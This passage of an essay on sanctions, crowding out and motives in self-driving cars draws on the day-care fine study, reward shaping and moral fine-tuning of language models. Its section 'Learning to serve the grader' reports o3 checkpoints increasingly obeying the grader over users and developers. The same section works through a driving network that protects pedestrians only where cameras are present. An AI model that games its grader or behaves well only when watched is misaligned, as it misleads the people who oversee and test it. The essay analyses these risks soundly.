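### The day-care fine

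In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested a small fine for late pickups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with the children when parents came late. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced the fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who were at least ten minutes late paid 10 shekels per child, or about $2.70. After 12 weeks, the researchers removed the fine and kept counting for another four.

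| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled at the centres with the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and cannot rule out either. The first is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract did not specify what would happen to someone who was often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. Once there was a fine, they had reason to think that nothing worse would happen. The second is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't exploit, and now saw it as a service they could buy.

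Only the change in the norm counts as crowding out. If passengers took a surcharge on selfish settings as a sign that the law tolerates them, a clear warning about prosecution could correct that belief, but it would probably do less if passengers felt they had paid for the right to endanger other people.

The day-care result may not apply widely. Survey participants who imagined a similar centre said a fine would make them late less often, and they returned to their earlier answers once the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

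### A fine that makes the car more selfish

In the case where swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian, a small fine could backfire. Suppose the passenger has chosen 0.5, and the state introduces a fine that adds 0.1 to the car's score for going straight:

| Situation | Passenger weight | Swerving | Going straight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
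| No fine | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | Swerves |
| Fine, same setting | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.55 | Swerves |
| Fine, and the passenger feels free to be selfish | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.28 | Goes straight |
| Fine removed, selfish setting kept | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.18 | Goes straight |

The fine pushes the car toward swerving, but the passenger's new setting pushes it further the other way, so the expected number of deaths rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Abolishing the fine would not reverse this rise if she kept the selfish setting, as the parents in Haifa kept arriving late after their fine ended.

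A smaller change in her setting would have done no harm in this crash. Without a fine, the car swerves at any setting below about 0.64, and the fine raises that limit to about 0.71. The fine therefore backfires only if it moves her setting past 0.71. The public-goods simulation by Contissa and colleagues penalizes selfish choices, but it can't show this effect because its agents have no sense of obligation that the penalty could weaken.

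A legal cap on selfishness could also lead some people to choose more selfishly. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld in which people became much less generous after someone in authority removed their most selfish options. A passenger who would have chosen 0.5 might likewise treat a cap of 0.6 as permission to choose 0.6. Unlike a fine, though, the cap would at least limit how selfish the setting could be.

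### How likely crowding out is

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2025) argue in *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation* that payments do little harm when people already have a selfish reason to act. Vaccination protects the person who gets it as well as other people, so it isn't clear evidence of unselfishness, and a payment can't weaken that evidence much further. Their experiments support this prediction.

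An impartial setting is closer to giving to charity, because the passenger's own choice only adds to her danger. If so, the first insurance discount could weaken her motivation, but raising the discount later should do little further harm. Charging more for a reckless driving style also seems less likely to weaken her motivation than charging for a selfish weight, since driving gently already protects her.

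But payments may weaken intrinsic motivation even for vaccination. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (UCLA Center for Health Policy Research, 2025) reports an experiment with 513 vaccine-hesitant adults. One in seven would have accepted a COVID-19 vaccine without payment but declined when asked to consider a payment. The idea of payment also made participants think the vaccine was less safe, so it may have discouraged them partly by suggesting a risk, much as the day-care fine conveyed information.

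*Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined experiments on conservation payments in which 2,894 farmers and other users of natural resources made 44,540 decisions. On average, payments increased conservation, and people did not conserve less after the payments ended. By contrast, *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) found in eight laboratory experiments that incentives could reduce voluntary cooperation even after they had ended. Crowding out is therefore possible, but there is no good reason to assume that every sanction on a car's setting would cause it.

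### What "intrinsic reward" means for a machine

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward function. Engineers sometimes add an "intrinsic" reward for exploring or trying something new, by analogy with a child who plays for the sake of playing.

Barto, Singh and Lewis explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards both depend on conditions inside and outside the system, so their source does not distinguish them. Food is an extrinsic reward, but it is less rewarding when an animal is full. Curiosity is intrinsic, but it depends on the outside world as well as on the animal's ability to predict it. Children start exploring soon after birth, so intrinsic rewards are not simply habits learned because they once led to food.

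Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), suggest that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ in degree. They distinguish between the reward that a system learns from and its fitness, a measure of success set by its designers or by evolution. Rewards directly connected to fitness, such as a reward for eating, are more extrinsic, while those connected indirectly, such as a reward for play, are more intrinsic.

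In one of their experiments, a simulated animal had to find food it could not see from a distance. The researchers tried different combinations of a reward for eating and a reward for doing something it had not done recently, then measured its fitness over 10,000 steps:

| Reward | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the animal acted at random | 60.5 |
| Best combination: mostly novelty, with a little for eating | 408.7 |

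When the animal was rewarded only for eating, it usually got stuck because it wrongly expected food in places where it had found some before. The reward for novelty kept it searching, which led to far more success than rewarding only eating, even though novelty was not a direct measure of success.

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" can be misleading when applied to a self-driving car. If designers judge the car by how many people it kills, a penalty for killing a pedestrian is directly connected to success, so Singh and colleagues would put it at the extrinsic end. A small reward for leaving cyclists plenty of room would be more intrinsic. But in everyday language, someone who avoids killing a pedestrian because she values his life is intrinsically motivated. So an engineer who says that a car has an intrinsic reward is not claiming that it values anyone's life.

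### Training aids and sanctions

Engineers also add rewards to speed up learning, and these can accidentally change what the agent learns. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes how Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start, earning points on part of every lap.

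The solution is to give each situation a number, called its potential, and reward only changes in potential. Suppose a car gains 3 points for every block it moves toward its destination and loses 3 for every block it moves away. A lap around the block now earns nothing overall. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this method, called potential-based shaping, never changes which behaviour is best. If Φ(*s*) is the potential of situation *s*, the extra reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

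*γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here *γ* is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total future reward the car can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then acts as well as possible. Over the rest of the trip, each potential that the car gains in one step cancels out in the next, and only the starting potential remains. With the extra rewards, the total becomes

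*Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*)

The same Φ(*s*) is subtracted from the value of every action available in that situation, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling all the rewards, any other kind of added reward can change the best behaviour in some environments. The base reward in the Ethical Decision Head remains part of the total reward throughout training, so unless it has this form, it could change what the network finally learns.

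A sanction has to change which behaviour earns the car the most reward. Suppose an engineer subtracts 10 points when a pedestrian is in danger and returns them when the danger ends. If the points come back whether the pedestrian escapes or dies, this is potential-based shaping, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged. To work as a sanction, the penalty must depend on what the car does or what happens to the pedestrian.

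Singh and colleagues point out that the effect of shaping fades as a system learns, whereas the rewards behind an animal's curiosity last. A weight on pedestrians' lives also lasts because it remains part of the system's objective, but the same is true of a permanent penalty in the reward function.

### When the sanction ends

A driver who slows down only because of a speed camera will speed up once the camera breaks. Removing the sanction is a less clear test of motivation in a car. Suppose two reward functions consider only risks to life. One weights the passenger and the pedestrian equally. The other weights the passenger at 0.8 and the pedestrian at 0.2, but adds a sanction of 0.6 for killing the pedestrian, so both functions rank every manoeuvre in the same order.

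If a car calculates these scores while driving, abolishing the sanction immediately makes the second version selfish. But if engineers use the functions to train two neural networks and then stop the training, abolishing the sanction changes neither car, because the networks no longer receive rewards. The second car would become selfish only if engineers retrained it without the sanction or let it keep learning. An observer could mistake its unchanged behaviour for care, but the behaviour persists only because training stopped before the sanction was abolished.

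Researchers in artificial societies have tried to build agents that adopt norms more deliberately. In *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010) consider internalisation more reliable than enforcing norms through social control, and think it takes fewer resources. An agent that has internalised a norm treats it as a goal in its own right and no longer follows it for rewards or to avoid punishment, so it can comply even when nobody is there to punish it.

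If a self-driving car could internalise norms, one such as "do not put passengers first" would begin as an outside rule with a penalty and later become one of the car's own goals. The car would still follow it after the penalty ended, without any new training. This resembles a person's change of motive more than a network that stopped learning does. But engineers would still decide which norms the car could adopt and under what conditions. A car that internalised whatever norm was common could also pick up a selfish one.

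### Agents with moral rewards

Another approach is to give an agent a moral reward from the start. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) did this in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that learned to play games such as the prisoner's dilemma. A utilitarian agent's reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. A duty-based agent lost points for betraying someone who had cooperated in the previous round. These rewards and penalties did not come from other players, and the paper calls them intrinsic.

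A player's moral reward affects how easily others can exploit it. Suppose two players get 75 points each if both cooperate and 30 each if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 90 and the other gets 10. A utilitarian player does best by cooperating even with someone who always betrays, because 90 + 10 is more than 30 + 30. A duty-based player has no such reason to keep cooperating. It resembles a passenger who would choose an impartial setting as long as others did too.

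Tennant and colleagues later extended this work to language models. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) built on it in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, training two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, on 400 worked examples each. All the examples were prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. One version learned from solutions that maximised its own expected payoff. The other learned from solutions that gave equal weight to its own expected payoff and the payoff it would get if the other player acted the same way. The second consideration is a simple version of Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same.

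The difference is easiest to see if both players choose at once. With the payoffs above, suppose a player expects the other to cooperate 30% of the time:

| Choice | Own expected payoff | Payoff if both do the same | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 29.5 | 75 | 52.25 |
| Betray | 48 | 30 | 39 |

A self-interested player betrays because 48 is more than 29.5. The moral player cooperates because 52.25 is more than 39.

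The training changed how the models played, but neither learned exactly the intended preferences. Lu and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to the "everyone does the same" test. The estimate for the moral version was 0.41, fairly close to the 0.5 in its examples. The estimate for the self-interested version was 0.17, which was further from the zero in its examples than the original GPT-4o's 0.05.

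Lu and colleagues then gave the models questions about self-driving cars, which had not been part of the training. All three always answered that it was moral to sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians. Their answers differed more when they were asked to imagine riding with a family member or a coworker, with twenty pedestrians at risk, and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car.

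| Model | Life-saving car, with family | Life-saving car, with coworker | Protective car, with family | Protective car, with coworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 66 | 71 | 14 | 21 |
| Self-interested version | 20 | 88 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral version | 66 | 67 | 7 | 2 |

The moral version treated family members and coworkers almost alike, as a universal rule would require. Lu and colleagues think the other version's answers fit self-interest, because it became much less willing to buy a life-saving car when a relative was on board. But a self-interested buyer should want the protective car, which this version rated at 0. This version's average of 20 is also misleading, because the reported spread is the largest possible for that average. The model must therefore have answered 100 in about one session in five and 0 in the rest.

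The experiment shows that a few hundred examples about money can change a model's answers about crashes, but not that the model applied the same preferences in both settings. The models often refused to answer, so Lu and colleagues had to tell them that the scenarios were hypothetical, and GPT-4o's earlier safety training may have influenced their answers. A car's driving network might respond to such training quite differently.

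### Learning to serve the grader

A system that learns from rewards may come to pursue whatever earns the reward. Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this with OpenAI's language model o3. They took versions from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often, which suggests that reinforcement learning had made the model more inclined to please whoever scored it.

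Driving networks are usually much simpler than o3 and may have no concept of a grader. But they can still learn to behave differently where a penalty is likely. Suppose a car has a passenger weight of 0.8, and its training imposes a sanction of 0.6 for killing a pedestrian, but only at junctions with cameras. The risks are again 50% for the passenger and 90% for the pedestrian:

| What the network can detect | Swerving | Going straight | What it learns |
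|---|---|---|---|
| A camera is present | 0.40 | 0.72 | To swerve |
| No camera is present | 0.40 | 0.18 | To go straight |
| Nothing about cameras, which are at half of the junctions | 0.40 | 0.45 | To swerve everywhere |

If the network can recognise cameras, it learns to protect pedestrians only at junctions that have them. Engineers could prevent this by applying the sanction at every junction in training, or by making sure the network cannot detect where it applies. They would also have to test the finished car at junctions without cameras, since it would look impartial at junctions with them.

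Human feedback could cause a similar problem. If raters judge a car's choices from short videos, a network may learn manoeuvres that look considerate rather than ones that reduce risk. A larger penalty in the reward function would not help if the raters still couldn't see the harm.

### Whether a weight is a motive

One could argue that a car has no motives, because a weight of 0.5 on a pedestrian's life is only an instruction. The car can't question the weight, regret a death or decide to care more. Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, distinguishes three levels of machine morality. Tools, such as search engines, only carry the values their engineers built into them. Assistants act independently and follow built-in ethical rules. Artificial moral agents can also reflect on their moral behaviour, argue about it and adjust it. A car with a fixed weight fits the description of an assistant,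 because it can't reflect on its own values. If the car has no motives, they belong to the passenger who chose the weight and the engineers who made the car obey it.

The opposite answer is that a car can have a motive, because a weight on pedestrians' lives works much as a motive does. A motive leads someone to make sacrifices for a goal in many different situations, and the weight leads the car to delay or endanger its passenger to protect pedestrians. Engineers put the weight there, but evolution gave animals their basic rewards, and hunger is still a motive. People can also act from care without reflecting on it, as a parent does when grabbing a child at the kerb.

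This argument works better for a car that uses the weight in every decision than for a neural network. The weight may have existed only in the network's training scores, and the network may have learned to respond to zebra crossings or cameras instead. To attribute a motive to it, engineers would need evidence that it protects pedestrians in unfamiliar situations and when no penalty applies.

It seems reasonable to say a car has a motive in this limited sense, as long as nobody concludes that it cares about pedestrians or deserves credit for sparing them.
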